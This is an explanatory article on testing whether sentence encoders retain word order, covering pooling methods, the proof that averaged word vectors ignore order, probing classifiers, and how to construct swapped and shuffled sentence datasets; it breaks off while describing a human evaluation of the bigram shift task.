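# Testing whether sentence encoders keep word order: detecting swapped and shuffled words from a single vector

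## Sentence vectors, probes and the question of word order

A sentence encoder is a model that maps a sentence of any length to a fixed-length list of numbers, called a sentence vector or sentence embedding. Search engines, clustering tools and text classifiers use these vectors largely because they are quick to compare. *Sentence-BERT* (Reimers and Gurevych, 2019) gives timings for finding the most similar pair among 10,000 sentences. Running every pair jointly through BERT, a widely used language model, takes about 50 million passes and about 65 hours. Encoding each sentence once takes about 5 seconds, and comparing the vectors takes about 0.01 seconds more.

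"The dog bit the man" and "the man bit the dog" contain the same words but describe different events. If an encoder gives both sentences the same vector, no program that receives only that vector can determine who bit whom. Whether this happens depends on how the encoder computes a vector for each word and how it combines those vectors into one. A short proof answers the question for one simple family of encoders, but the rest have to be tested by experiment.

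### Encoders and pooling

The simplest encoder looks up a fixed vector for each word in a table and averages these vectors. The average is called a bag of vectors. Word2vec, GloVe and fastText are tables of this kind, learned from large text collections. The GloVe table in *Semantic burstiness across principal directions of textual variation* (2026) has about 400,000 entries of 300 numbers each.

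A recurrent network reads the words one at a time and updates a running state. If x_t is the vector of word number t, the state after that word is h_t = f(x_t, h_(t−1)). Because each state depends on the previous one, reading "dog" and then "man" generally leaves the network in a different state from reading "man" and then "dog". This literature often uses the LSTM (long short-term memory), a recurrent network whose learned gates regulate how much of the old state to keep. A bidirectional LSTM, or BiLSTM, runs one LSTM forwards through the sentence and another backwards, then joins their states at each word.

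Convolutional networks slide a small window along the sentence and compute a vector from each window. Each position in the window has its own weights, so "dog bit" and "bit dog" give different results. Stacking layers lets each vector cover more words. Conneau, Kruszewski and colleagues (2018), in *What you can cram into a single $&!#\* vector*, used eight layers with windows three words wide.

The transformer, which Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017) introduced in *Attention Is All You Need*, processes all the tokens of a sentence (words or pieces of words) in parallel. In each layer, self-attention computes for every token a weighted average over the sentence's tokens, with weights that depend on how well their contents match. This step doesn't use the tokens' positions, so Vaswani and colleagues added to each token's input vector a position encoding, a pattern of sines and cosines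 that differs from position to position. Many later models instead rotate the vectors that determine the attention weights, by an angle that grows with position. *Position Encoding in Transformers* (Li, 2026) surveys these and other methods.

Recurrent, convolutional and transformer encoders all produce one vector per word or token, and a pooling rule turns these into a single sentence vector. Average pooling (or mean pooling) adds the vectors and divides by their number. Maximum pooling keeps the largest value in each dimension. Last-vector pooling keeps only the final vector, which makes sense if the model reads from left to right, since only that vector can then depend on the whole sentence. BERT-style models also place a special token at the start, and its vector can serve as the sentence vector.

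Averaging is the usual choice today. It gave the best results of the pooling rules compared in *EmbeddingGemma* (2025), ahead of a learned weighting with many more parameters. The model in *Gemini Embedding* (2025) also uses it. The encoders in *Giga-Embeddings* (2026) started as left-to-right language models, but their developers removed the restriction on looking ahead and then used averaging. The model in *Compass-Embedding v4* (2026) keeps that restriction, so it uses the vector of an end-of-sequence marker appended to the text.

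### Why a bag of vectors cannot register order

Let w₁, …, wₙ be the fixed vectors of the words in a sentence, and let π be any reordering of the positions 1 to n.

The intact sentence has the vector m = (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₙ) / n.

The reordered sentence has the vector (w_π(1) + w_π(2) + … + w_π(n)) / n, which equals m because the sum has the same terms.

Suppose the word vectors are dog = (3, 0), bit = (3, 3) and man = (0, 3). "Dog bit man" and "man bit dog" then have the same sum, (6, 6), and the same average, (2, 2). Maximum pooling, which takes the largest value in each dimension, gives (3, 3) for both sentences. Last-vector pooling gives different results, (0, 3) and (3, 0), but with fixed word vectors it keeps only the final word's vector.

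No classifier can therefore use m to tell intact sentences from reordered ones. If a test includes every sentence in both versions, the classifier receives the same input for both and must give the same answer, so it is right exactly once per pair, which is 50%. If the intact and altered sentences come from different originals, the expected accuracy on new sentences is still 50% as long as the experimenter decides at random which sentences to alter, because the words present then carry no information about the label. Conneau and colleagues measured 50.8% for averaged fastText vectors on bigram shift, the task of spotting a swap of two adjacent words. Their test set had 10,000 sentences, for which sampling error alone is about half a percentage point.

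### How averaged token vectors escape the proof

The proof needs one assumption, that "dog" has the same vector wherever it appears. *Semantic burstiness across principal directions of textual variation* uses fixed vectors because shuffling a text then changes only the order of its vectors. Models such as BERT, by contrast, give the same word different vectors in different contexts.

A toy encoder can add context to the three vectors above by adding to each word's vector the original vector of the word before it. "Dog bit man" becomes (3, 0), (6, 3), (3, 6), with average (4, 3). "Man bit dog" becomes (0, 3), (3, 6), (6, 3), with average (3, 4). The averages now differ, so a classifier could separate them. But the encoder still records order poorly. Its total is always twice the sum of the original word vectors, minus the last word's vector, so swapping two words in the middle of a longer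 sentence would not change the average. The proof no longer rules out detection once an encoder uses context, but whether a given encoder registers a given change remains open.

Context alone is also not enough to encode word order. If every token in a transformer can attend to every other but there is no position signal, reordering the input only reorders the output. For a list of input vectors X and a reordering P, Attn(PX) = P Attn(X). *On the Geometry of Positional Encodings in Transformers* (2026) extends this from one layer to the whole stack by induction. Each token's output vector depends on the entire sentence, but the collection of output vectors, and therefore their average, is the same for every word order.

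Position encodings break this symmetry only in combination with the layers that follow. If an encoder added a position vector p_i to each word vector and averaged immediately, the result would be the average of the word vectors plus the average of the position vectors, which is the same for every order. In the later layers, "dog" in second place and "dog" in fifth place have different vectors, so they attend to the other tokens with different weights and produce different outputs. The sum of the outputs can therefore change with word order.

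A causal mask, which lets each token draw only on itself and the tokens before it, also provides information about word order. The token "dog" can draw only on "the" and itself in "the dog bit the man", but on the whole sentence in "the man bit the dog". In *Position Information Emerges in Causal Transformers Without Positional Encodings*, Zuo, Guerzhoy and Guerzhoy (2025) trained small transformers with a causal mask and no position encodings on tasks such as reversing a string of digits. The models generally reached accuracies above 90%.

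Averaging still loses information even when every token vector depends on word order. The average keeps the centre of the token vectors but not their spread, so two different sets of vectors can have nearly the same average. *Why Mean Pooling Works* (Hara, Kurita and colleagues, 2026) measures this loss with a score from 0 to 1, which is high when two texts have similar averages but different spreads. Over 499,500 pairs of Wikipedia texts, the score averaged 0.396 for plain BERT and 0.018 for GTE-base, a BERT model trained further to produce text vectors. Seven of the eight encoders with such further training scored lower than the models they started from. These results are reassuring about averaging in general but are weaker evidence about word order, because the pairs were different texts drawn at random, and two orders of one sentence are much more alike.

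### Probes

Success on downstream tasks, as researchers call practical uses, does not show whether a vector keeps word order. In the comparison by Reimers and Gurevych, averaged GloVe vectors, which provably ignore order, reached a mean correlation of 61.32 (on a scale where 100 is perfect) with human judgements of sentence similarity, against 54.81 for averaged BERT vectors without further training. Downstream tasks mix many demands, and a vector that records only which words are present can often meet them.

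A probe is a small classifier that takes the sentence vector as its only input and predicts one property of the sentence, with labels such as "intact" or "altered". The experimenter freezes the encoder's parameters, encodes a set of labelled sentences, trains the probe on the resulting vectors, and measures its accuracy on sentences not used in training. If the encoder were not frozen, it could learn the property during the test. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, describes this set-up with two functions. The model f maps a sentence x to a representation f(x), and the probe g maps f(x) to a property z. The accuracy depends on g and the labelled data as well as on f, so it never measures the encoder alone.

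The method assumes that if a classifier can read a property out of the vector, the vector encodes it. *Fine-Grained Analysis of Sentence Embeddings Using Auxiliary Prediction Tasks* (Adi, Kermany and colleagues, 2016) adds that if no classifier can be trained to predict a property, the vector does not encode it, or at least it is "not encoded in a useful way". That qualification is needed because a failed probe shows only that this classifier, with this training data, could not find the property. The bag of vectors is an exception because a proof covers every possible probe.

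Zhang and McCoy (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations*, give a recent answer to the question about the dog and the man. They built sentences on the template "the [subject] will [verb] the [object]", drawing both nouns from the same list of 77 occupations. They then trained linear probes, which can only weight and add up the numbers in the vector, to identify the subject, verb and object. The probes reached high accuracy on three embedding models (ModernBERT, EmbeddingGemma and Qwen3-Embedding-8B). With a bag of vectors, a probe could at best identify the two occupations and would have to guess which was the subject. Current encoders therefore do distinguish subject from object in simple sentences. The result doesn't show whether they encode position or grammatical role, because the subject always comes first in this template and the probe could use either.

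Their explanation of how one vector can hold such facts is that the model binds each word to a role before adding. It binds them with the outer product, which multiplies every number in the word's vector by every number in the role's vector. Suppose subject = (1, 0) and object = (0, 1), while dog is still (3, 0) and man is still (0, 3). Dog as subject plus man as object gives a table with the rows (3, 0) and (0, 3), and swapping the roles gives the rows (0, 3) and (3, 0). Multiplying either table by the subject vector returns its first column, which is "dog" for the first table and "man" for the second. A linear probe can carry out that step. Sums of this form, after a learned linear transformation, accounted for over 90% of the variance in the embedding models' vectors.

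A probe can also fail to recover information that a vector holds. In the same work, Zhang and McCoy trained small recurrent networks to copy or reverse sequences of six tokens. The networks did this without error, so the encoder's final state must have held every token and its position. Yet for some of the networks, including LSTMs, linear probes recovered the tokens at certain positions only imperfectly. Non-linear probes can miss information too. Conneau and colleagues trained a BiLSTM to reproduce its input sentence, which requires it to store the words. Their non-linear probe then identified which of 1,000 words a sentence contained only 17.5% of the time, against 91.6% for a bag of vectors. They suggested that the network stores words in a complex form that the probe cannot easily read. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) likewise distinguishes between whether information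 is present and whether it is linearly decodable.

### The procedure in outline

A test of word order with altered sentences runs through six steps.

1. Choose the question. Noticing that a sentence is scrambled is a different ability from keeping track of who did what to whom, and a test of one can miss the other.
2. Alter some of the sentences and leave the rest intact. The alteration can be a swap of two neighbouring words, a full shuffle, or a role swap, which exchanges subject and object and leaves the sentence grammatical.
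3. Encode every sentence with the frozen encoder, using one fixed pooling rule, and store the vectors with their labels.
4. Train the probe on one part of the data, choose its settings on another, and measure accuracy on a third.
5. Run the controls. A bag of vectors belongs among them, because the proof fixes its expected score at 50%: if it lands clearly higher, the altered sentences differ from the intact ones in something besides order, and the data need repair. Other controls measure how much the probe can memorise and how well an encoder with random weights does.
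6. Interpret the score against chance and against the controls. A high score supports the claim that the vector carries a readable trace of the alteration. Whether the model draws on that trace in its own work is a separate matter, since the probe is trained after the model and plays no part in its predictions. Settling it takes an intervention on the model.

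## An earlier design: predicting which of two words came first

Two years before the bigram shift test, Adi and colleagues tested word order without altering the sentences. Their probe receives a sentence vector and the vectors of two words from the sentence, and predicts which word came first. If the sentence is "the dog bit the man" and the words are "dog" and "man", the right answer is "dog". The work appeared in 2016, and again in 2017 at ICLR, a machine learning conference. Its oddest result is that averaged word vectors scored 70%, even though averaging discards word order.

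### The experiment

Adi and colleagues took 200,000 sentences from Wikipedia, using 150,000 to train the probe, 25,000 to choose its settings and 25,000 to test it. They picked two random words from each sentence and made two examples, one with the pair in its original order and one with the pair reversed. This gave 300,000 training examples, and a probe that always gives the same answer scores 50%. They deliberately used sentences the encoders had already been trained on, to test each encoder on what were presumably its best vectors, so the scores may overstate how well the encoders handle unfamiliar text.

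They compared two kinds of encoder. One averages word2vec vectors. The other is an LSTM autoencoder, in which one LSTM reads the sentence and a second, the decoder, learns to rebuild it from the first one's final state. That final state is the sentence vector, and they set the decoder aside after training. They trained both kinds on a million Wikipedia sentences, at sizes from 100 to 1,000 dimensions. They also tested skip-thought, a pretrained recurrent encoder with 4,800 dimensions that had learned to predict the sentences before and after the one it reads. Skip-thought is much larger and was trained on a different corpus, so its scores are not directly comparable with the others.

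The probe was a neural network with one hidden layer, as wide as its input. A linear probe would not have worked. Its score for a sentence vector s and words w₁ and w₂ would be a·s + b·w₁ + c·w₂, where a, b and c are learned weights. Reversing the words changes this score by (b − c)·(w₁ − w₂), which does not contain s, so a linear probe would give the higher score to the same order of "dog" and "man" in every sentence. The hidden layer lets the probe combine the words with the sentence.

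The 1,000-dimension LSTM reached 91%, skip-thought 81.1% and the averaged vectors 70%. The LSTM encoded order better with more dimensions, but improved little beyond 500.

Two companion tasks used the same sentences. In the word-content task, the probe receives a sentence vector and a word vector and predicts whether the word occurs in the sentence. Averaged vectors of 100 and 300 dimensions did much better than the LSTMs. In the length task, the probe receives only the sentence vector and predicts which of eight length ranges the sentence falls into. Always choosing the most common range scores 20.1%. The LSTMs scored between 82% and 87%, and the averaged vectors between 45% and 65%.

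A probe can estimate a sentence's length from the average of its word vectors, even though dividing by the number of words, n, seems to remove that information. It can do so because the norm of the average, meaning its length as an arrow, depends on n. If every word vector has norm 1 and points in a random direction, the vectors partly cancel, and their average has a norm of about 1/√n, which is 0.45 for 5 words, 0.22 for 20 and 0.12 for 70. Adi and colleagues found that the norms of their averages did shrink as sentences grew longer. When they replaced every word with a random one, accuracy on the length task fell only slightly, so the probe was not relying mainly on words typical of long sentences. An alteration meant to test word order must therefore keep the number of words the same, or even a bag of vectors could detect it.

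### How averaged vectors reached 70%

The proof that a bag of vectors cannot encode word order still holds. But the probe in this experiment also receives two word vectors, and in ordinary English some words usually come before others.

A probe can score well above chance at predicting which of two words came first, even with no information about the sentence except the two words themselves. If word a comes before word b in a share q of the sentences that contain both, the probe does best by always predicting the more common order, which is right with probability max(q, 1 − q). In an invented example, "the" precedes "dog" in 90% of the sentences containing both, so the probe is right 90% of the time on that pair. "Dog" and "man" come in either order equally often, so it is right 50% of the time on that one. A test split evenly between these two kinds of pairs would give a score of 70%.

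Adi and colleagues tested this explanation by removing the sentence vector and training the probe on the word pairs alone. For averaged vectors, the score fell by only about 3 percentage points, so roughly 17 of the 20 points above chance came from the pair. For the LSTM, the score dropped significantly, so its sentence vectors contained information that the pairs lacked.

The last 3 points don't contradict the proof either, because an average records which other words are in the sentence, and those words can change which order is more likely. "He" usually precedes "is" in statements such as "he is here", but follows it in questions such as "where is he". A probe that detects "where" from the average should therefore switch its prediction. It still has no information about the order of this particular sentence beyond what the vocabulary suggests. Adi and colleagues proposed an explanation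 of this kind, based on correlations between word order and the presence of specific words.

The 50% baseline is therefore too low for this task. Reversing every pair keeps the probe from gaining by always giving the same answer, but the probe can still guess correctly when two words usually appear in a particular order. The LSTM's 91% is less impressive compared with the roughly 67% that word pairs alone gave in the averaged-vector experiment, although the gap is still large.

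### The same test on scrambled sentences

As a second check, Adi and colleagues shuffled the words of each sentence at random to make a dataset called PERMUTED, then repeated all three tasks with the encoders they had trained on natural sentences. In PERMUTED, any two words are equally likely to come in either order, whatever other words are present, so q is always one half.

As the proof requires, the averaged vectors fell to chance on word order and kept their scores for length and word content.

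The LSTM lost only a little accuracy on word order. Although it had learned from ordinary English, its vectors also recorded the order of words in sequences that no one would write. This test cannot show whether the small loss occurred because the encoder depends slightly on normal word order or because the task is harder when the probe can no longer rely on usual orders.

The decoder did much worse than the probe on scrambled sentences. Adi and colleagues compared the rebuilt sentences with the originals using BLEU, a score based on shared word sequences. For the 1,000-dimension model, BLEU fell from 32.5 on natural sentences to 8.2 on scrambled ones. The probe could therefore predict the order of two words from vectors that the model's own decoder could no longer turn back into the right sentence. Adi and colleagues concluded that most of the model's knowledge of English is in the decoder.

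Skip-thought behaved differently from the LSTM autoencoder:

| Skip-thought accuracy | Length | Word content | Word order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural sentences | 82.1% | 79.7% | 81.1% |
| Scrambled sentences | 68.2% | 76.4% | 76.5% |

The 4.6-point drop on word order could be due to the task being harder, since the usual order of word pairs is no longer a guide in scrambled sentences. But that order doesn't help in counting words, so its loss can't explain the 13.9-point drop on length. This supports the conclusion that skip-thought is specialised for natural text and encodes scrambled text less faithfully. It still kept much of the word order, since its 76.5% on scrambled sentences is far above chance and can't be explained by general statistics.

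### Keeping the word pair and controlling the sentences

The word-content task originally allowed a similar shortcut. When Adi and colleagues drew absent words at random from the whole corpus, the probe tended to memorise which words were usually labelled present. They fixed this by drawing absent words only from those that were present in other examples. A similar fix for word order would use sentences in which each pair of words appears about equally often in both orders.

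Ettinger, Elgohary and colleagues (2018), in *Assessing Composition in Sentence Vector Representations*, came close to this by generating their sentences with a program. They cited the 70% result as a reason not to rely on naturally occurring text. Their probes tested only 14 nouns and verbs. All the nouns referred to people, and every noun could sensibly be the subject of any of the verbs and the object of any verb that took an object. The sentences ranged from "the student called the man" to longer ones with passives and relative clauses. The probe received the sentence vector, a noun and a verb, and predicted whether the noun came before the verb.

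Another task, about meaning, was to decide whether the noun performed the verb's action. In "the student was helped by the professor", "student" comes before the verb, but the professor did the helping. Each task had 4,000 training and 1,000 test examples. The encoders were averaged word2vec vectors, an LSTM autoencoder trained on deliberately damaged input, two versions of skip-thought, and InferSent, a BiLSTM with maximum pooling trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another.

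| Encoder | Are both words present? | Does the noun come first? | Does the noun perform the action? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Averaged word2vec | 97.1% | 55.0% | 51.3% |
| LSTM autoencoder | 79.8% | 92.9% | 63.7% |
| Skip-thought, forwards | 88.1% | 93.2% | 62.3% |
| Skip-thought, both directions | 79.4% | 88.7% | 63.2% |
| InferSent | 70.1% | 86.4% | 50.1% |

With controlled sentences, averaged vectors scored 55.0%, down from 70% in the earlier study, while every recurrent encoder stayed above 86%. This gave Ettinger and colleagues more confidence that the recurrent encoders record the word order of the sentence itself. The averaged vectors still scored 5 points above chance, which is about three times the sampling error for 1,000 examples, so the effect is probably real. It can't come from the word pair alone, because the probe scored at chance when random numbers replaced the sentence vector.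 Some regularity linking the pair to the rest of the vocabulary must have remained. Ettinger and colleagues attributed it to a slight bias from using only noun-verb pairs.

The last column is a reason for caution about treating word order as a stand-in for meaning. InferSent scored 86.4% on which word came first and 50.1% on who performed the action. With 4,000 training examples, this doesn't prove that the information about roles was missing, but it was clearly much harder to read than the order. The test could separate position from role because its sentence structures varied, unlike the fixed template of Zhang and McCoy.

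### Separating the word vectors from the sentence vector

Another way to avoid mixing the two sources is to drop one of them, as Ravishankar, Abdou and colleagues (2022) did with the sentence vector in *Word Order Does Matter (And Shuffled Language Models Know It)*. They ran sentences through RoBERTa, a BERT-style transformer, and gave a linear probe only the output vectors of two words. A linear probe is enough here because it can estimate a position from each output vector and subtract one position from the other.

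The probe scored between 80% and 82% with training sets of 2,000 to 10,000 examples. It scored between 50% and 53% on a version of RoBERTa trained without position encodings, which serves as a control because its vectors still identify the words. The low control scores show that the usual order of word pairs helped the probe very little in this set-up, perhaps because the probe was linear and had far fewer examples than the 300,000 that Adi and colleagues used. The result shows that the separate word vectors carry position, but doesn't establish whether position survives pooling into a single vector.

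Conneau and colleagues dropped the word vectors, which they described as "polluting sentence-level evaluation", and gave the probe only the sentence vector. To test word content, they had the probe choose which of 1,000 words the sentence contained. To test word order, they replaced the question of which of two words came first with bigram shift, on which averaged word vectors score at chance.

General statistics of English still help with bigram shift, because a swap often produces an unusual pair of neighbours. A simple classifier given the word pairs from the text itself reaches 63.8%. But a probe can use unusual neighbours only if the sentence vector retains some information about which words were adjacent, so the shortcut that raised averaged vectors to 70% in the earlier design no longer works.

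The change also has drawbacks. The word-pair task tests the actual order of two named words and works on any sequence, even a scrambled one, which let Adi and colleagues show that their LSTM stores the order of arbitrary strings of words. Bigram shift needs a normal order for the swap to disturb. An encoder could pass it by recording only that something in the sentence looks odd, without keeping enough information to tell which word came first. An encoder could also store the order of every word and still do poorly if the probe had too little data to learn what normal English looks like.

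The two designs also test word order at different distances. Two words picked at random from a 20-word sentence are on average 7 positions apart, and only one such pair in ten is adjacent. If an encoder recorded the order of every pair except adjacent ones, a probe could score 95% on the word-pair task by guessing the rest. The LSTM's 91% is therefore compatible with its encoding almost nothing about the order of neighbouring words. In *Analysis of sentence embedding models using prediction tasks in natural language processing*, Adi, Kermany and colleagues (2017) returned to their earlier results and reported that word distance and word frequency affect how well models encode order and content. Bigram shift tests only neighbours, so a good score on it is little evidence that the vector also keeps the order of words far apart.

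## Altering the sentences

A test with altered sentences needs two sets that differ only in word order. Small mistakes in making them can let a probe succeed without information about order, or make it fail on sentences that have nothing wrong with them.

### The bigram shift dataset

Conneau and colleagues took their sentences from the Toronto Book Corpus, a collection of novels, and kept those of 5 to 28 words. The training set has 100,000 sentences, and the validation and test sets have 10,000 each. In half of each set, they swapped a random pair of adjacent words, so that "What are you doing out there?" became "What you are doing out there?" The intact and altered sentences hardly differ in length or vocabulary. A classifier given only the number of words scored 50.6%, and one given only the words, without their order, scored 49.5%.

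The paper doesn't specify whether every adjacent pair could be swapped. Mohebbi, Modarressi and Pilehvar (2021), in *Exploring the Role of BERT Token Representations to Explain Sentence Probing Results*, attribute to Conneau and colleagues a rule that excludes sentence beginnings and punctuation marks from swapping. Conneau and colleagues showed two more altered sentences in a conference talk, "This new was information ." and "We 're married getting ." The first word and the final punctuation mark stay in place in all three examples, which fits the rule. If any adjacent pair could be swapped, including punctuation, this would happen by chance about one time in six, so the examples support the rule but don't prove it. An altered sentence in the data that began "are What you" would disprove it.

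Conneau and colleagues also don't say whether a sentence can appear in both its intact and altered forms in the bigram shift data. They ruled this out for two related tasks, one that replaces a noun or verb and one that reverses two clauses. Users can check by sorting the words of each sentence alphabetically, because the intact and altered versions would give the same list.

Including both the intact and altered versions of a sentence does most harm when one is in the training set and the other is in the test set. A swap may change the sentence vector only slightly, so a probe that has memorised the intact version will tend to call the altered one intact too, and its score will understate how much word-order information the vector holds. *Variation and generality in encoding of syntactic anomaly information in sentence embeddings* (Wu and Ettinger, 2021) used both versions of every sentence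 but always kept them in the same part of the data. With this split, averaged GloVe vectors scored exactly at chance on all three of the paper's reordering tasks. However, including both versions halves the number of different sentences in a dataset of a given size.

The released data don't record which words moved. The copy on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models and datasets, gives only the sentence, a label and an index number. The labels are "O" for original and "I" for inverted, which is easy to misread as "intact". Analysing the results by position requires making new swaps and storing their positions, as Mohebbi and colleagues did with the test sentences labelled "O".

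### One sentence, altered in eight ways

The following sentence has twelve different words. It has no capital letter or full stop, so only the order of the words can change.

*the old dog chased a young cat but nobody tried to help*

Swapping the adjacent words "old" and "dog" gives "the dog old chased a young cat but nobody tried to help". An adjacent swap damages the grammar at one point, leaves the other ten words in place, and rarely hides the meaning. The amount of damage depends on the words. This swap rearranges a single phrase, whereas swapping "dog" and "chased" disrupts both the subject and the verb phrase. In *Syntactic Perturbations Reveal Representational Correlates of Hierarchical Phrase Structure*, Alleman, Mamou and colleagues (2021) compared these two kinds of swap and graded them by the number of phrase boundaries between the words. Words in the same phrase also tend to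 occur together more often, which could explain a difference between the two kinds without any role for grammar. They therefore repeated the comparison separately for pairs that are strongly associated in text and pairs that are not.

A phrase swap exchanges whole phrases and leaves each one intact. Wu and Ettinger exchanged the verb and its object, which turns "the old dog chased a young cat but nobody tried to help" into "the old dog a young cat chased but nobody tried to help", an order that is wrong for English. Alleman and colleagues swapped randomly chosen phrases and, as a control, stretches of the same lengths that were not phrases. In this example, a matching control exchanges "dog" and "chased a young", giving "the old chased a young dog cat but nobody tried to help". Both swaps move one word past three others, so if an encoder reacts more strongly to the control, the number of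 words moved can't be the reason.

A block shuffle cuts the sentence into blocks of equal length and puts the blocks in random order, keeping the word order inside each block. Two-word blocks can give "cat but the old to help a young nobody tried dog chased", and three-word blocks "cat but nobody the old dog tried to help chased a young". Alleman and colleagues used blocks of one to seven words to find the distance over which a model's vectors depend on word order. Taktasheva, Mikhailov and Artemova (2021), in *Shaking Syntactic Trees on the Sesame Street*, have a task with a similar name, NgramShift, but it rearranges the words inside a single phrase of two to four words, so that "go to school yesterday" becomes "go school to yesterday".

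A local scramble, roughly the opposite of a block shuffle, keeps every word near its original position but destroys the grammar, as in "old the chased dog young a but cat tried nobody help to". In *When classifying grammatical role, BERT doesn't care about word order*, Papadimitriou, Futrell and Mahowald (2022) moved words by at most two places to test whether rough position was enough for a probe to tell subjects from objects in BERT. It was not enough, because accuracy was close to chance where the nouns alone would lead to the wrong answer.

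A full shuffle, such as "to cat the nobody young help chased but old a tried dog", reliably preserves only the words and how many there are.

Clause inversion gives "nobody tried to help but the old dog chased a young cat". Both clauses are still grammatical, but they fit together less well because the reader no longer knows what kind of help nobody tried to give. Conneau and colleagues used this alteration for their coordination inversion task. Taktasheva and colleagues moved clauses by a more general method, rotating the parts of a sentence around its main verb, which produced sentences such as "That she has been resurrected he manages to tell her".

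A role swap gives "a young cat chased the old dog but nobody tried to help", a normal sentence about a different event, so a probe has nothing odd to detect. Asking whether the sentence is intact makes sense only if the swap tends to produce nonsense, as in Wu and Ettinger's example "A bike wearing a yellow scarf rides a man." Detecting that swap requires knowing something about bikes as well as word order.

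Papadimitriou and colleagues avoided this problem by using their probe to predict whether a given noun was a subject or an object. They exchanged subject and object only if both were singular or both plural, so that the verb still agreed with its subject. They also excluded pronouns, because "he" would have to become "him", and nouns in compounds or full names, which the exchange would split.

### Counting what changes

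Swapping two neighbouring words inside a sentence, so that a b c d becomes a c b d, breaks the adjacent pairs ab, bc and cd. Swapping the first two or last two words breaks only two pairs. An interior swap breaks 3 of the 4 pairs in a five-word sentence, 3 of 11 in a 12-word sentence and 3 of 27 in a 28-word sentence. The same alteration therefore disturbs a short sentence much more than a long one, which is a good reason to report accuracy by length.

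For a full shuffle of n different words, the average number of surviving pairs follows from a short count.

1. The words can stand in n! orders, all equally likely.
2. To count the orders that keep "old dog" together, treat the two words as one. That leaves n − 1 items, which can stand in (n − 1)! orders.
3. The pair therefore survives with probability (n − 1)!/n! = 1/n.
4. There are n − 1 pairs, so on average (n − 1)/n of a pair survives.

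This is 11/12, or about 0.92, for 12 words, and it is below one for every length.

A block shuffle keeps every pair of adjacent words inside a block, so it can break only the pairs that join two blocks. Splitting a twelve-word sentence into two-word blocks gives five joins. On average, 5/6 of a join survives, so the shuffle breaks about 4.2 pairs. Three-word blocks give three joins, and the shuffle breaks 2.25 pairs on average. A single adjacent swap breaks more pairs than that, even though the shuffle moves most of the words.

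Counting broken pairs of neighbouring words is only one way to measure the damage. The word-pair test of Adi and colleagues used the relative order of any two words, and a 12-word sentence has 66 such pairs. Swapping two adjacent words reverses one of them. Inverting the clauses breaks only two neighbouring pairs but reverses 39 of the 66, because every word of one clause moves past every word of the other (7 × 4 = 28) and all 11 of these words move to the other side of "but".

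| Alteration | Neighbouring pairs broken, of 11 | Word pairs reversed, of 66 |
|---|---|---|
| Adjacent swap | 3 | 1 |
| Verb-object swap | 3 | 3 |
| Role swap | 3 | 15 |
| Clause inversion | 2 | 39 |
| Three-word blocks (average) | 2.3 | 27 |
| Two-word blocks (average) | 4.2 | 30 |
| Local scramble (the example above) | 11 | 6 |
| Full shuffle (average) | 10.1 | 33 |

The alterations rank very differently in the two columns. If an encoder stored only which words were neighbours, the local scramble would be easy to detect and clause inversion would be hard, while the reverse would be true if it stored only rough positions.

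A full shuffle is severe on both counts, so it is easy to detect and is a poor test of fine sensitivity. Suppose an encoder registers each new pair of neighbours with 20% probability, independently of the others. It would detect an adjacent swap, which creates three new pairs, 49% of the time, and a full shuffle, which creates about ten, 89% of the time. For an encoder with a 40% probability per pair, the figures would be 78% and 99%. The two encoders' detection rates therefore differ by about 30 percentage points on the swap but only 10 on the full shuffle.

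### Errors of construction

Some swaps leave an acceptable sentence. "She quickly left" and "she left quickly" are both good English, but one would be labelled "altered". If a share e of the altered sentences read normally, a perfect judge of acceptability gets all of those wrong and scores 1 − e/2 on a balanced test.

How often an altered sentence is still well formed depends on the language. Taktasheva and colleagues built their tests in English, Swedish and Russian. Russian accepts all six orders of subject, verb and object, so a verb-object swap that is an error in English may produce an ordinary sentence in Russian. The researchers wrote rules for each language to remove clause rotations that were still well formed.

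Repeated words cause a similar problem. Swapping the two middle words of "he had had enough" leaves the sentence unchanged but still changes its label. Repetition also makes a full shuffle preserve more adjacent pairs than the formula predicts. In "the dog bit the man", either "the" can land before "dog", so that pair survives with probability 2/5 instead of 1/5. The same holds for "bit the" and "the man". The probability for "dog bit" is still 1/5, so the expected number of surviving pairs is 1.4, compared with 0.8 for five different words.

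A shuffle can also leave the sentence unchanged, or nearly so, by chance. If the experimenter cuts a 12-word sentence into a block of seven words and a block of five, shuffling the blocks returns the original half the time. With four blocks of three words, it does so one time in 24. Abdou, Ravishankar and colleagues describe a stricter procedure, used to prepare training text for some of the models they studied, that moves every token to a new position. But even this can leave most of the order intact. Moving "help" to the front of the example sentence shifts all twelve words but breaks only one pair of neighbours. Counting the broken pairs and discarding any result with too few is safer.

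Putting all sentences in lower case prevents capital letters from revealing which ones were altered. If "The" moves to second place and keeps its capital, a probe can succeed by detecting a capital in an unusual position. If the experimenter capitalises the new first word instead, the altered sentence no longer has the same words. Taktasheva and colleagues print an example in which "She wanted to go to London" becomes "Wanted London go she to to". An encoder with separate vectors for "She" and "she" receives different words, so a probe could detect the change even from an unordered bag of vectors.

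Keeping the first word in place is safer, because some tokenisers (programs that split text into tokens) give a word a different token at the start of a text than after a space. The final punctuation mark should stay in place too, because a full stop in mid-sentence is an easy clue that the sentence has been altered and has little to do with word order.

Transformers split rarer words into pieces, and the experimenter can shuffle before or after the split. Shuffling first is better for testing word order because it keeps the pieces of each word together. Shuffling after the split breaks up the words themselves, so a probe could detect the fragments instead of the changed order. Abdou and colleagues compared the two methods on 50,000 sentences and found that more of the originally neighbouring pieces stayed next to each other when the shuffle came first. When whole words are shuffled, the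 formula for surviving pairs applies to words, not tokens.

The choice of sentences can also introduce a difference between the altered and unaltered halves. A role swap needs a clause with a suitable subject and object. If the experimenter filters for such clauses only when picking sentences to alter, the altered half will contain more of them, and a probe can learn to recognise their vocabulary. The experimenter therefore has to filter all the sentences before randomly choosing which to alter.

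A bag-of-vectors control can detect a filter applied to only one class of sentences, or a capital letter moved to another word. It can't detect swaps that leave a sentence acceptable, stray full stops or broken-up words, because these don't change the list of words or tokens. The only way to find them is to read a sample of the altered sentences.

### How well people detect the swap

Because some altered sentences read normally, Conneau and colleagues measured how well people do on bigram shift. They used Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay, and accepted only participants from English-speaking countries. The participants judged whether each of 1,000 random test sentences was acceptable or inverted, with at least 10 judgements per sentence.

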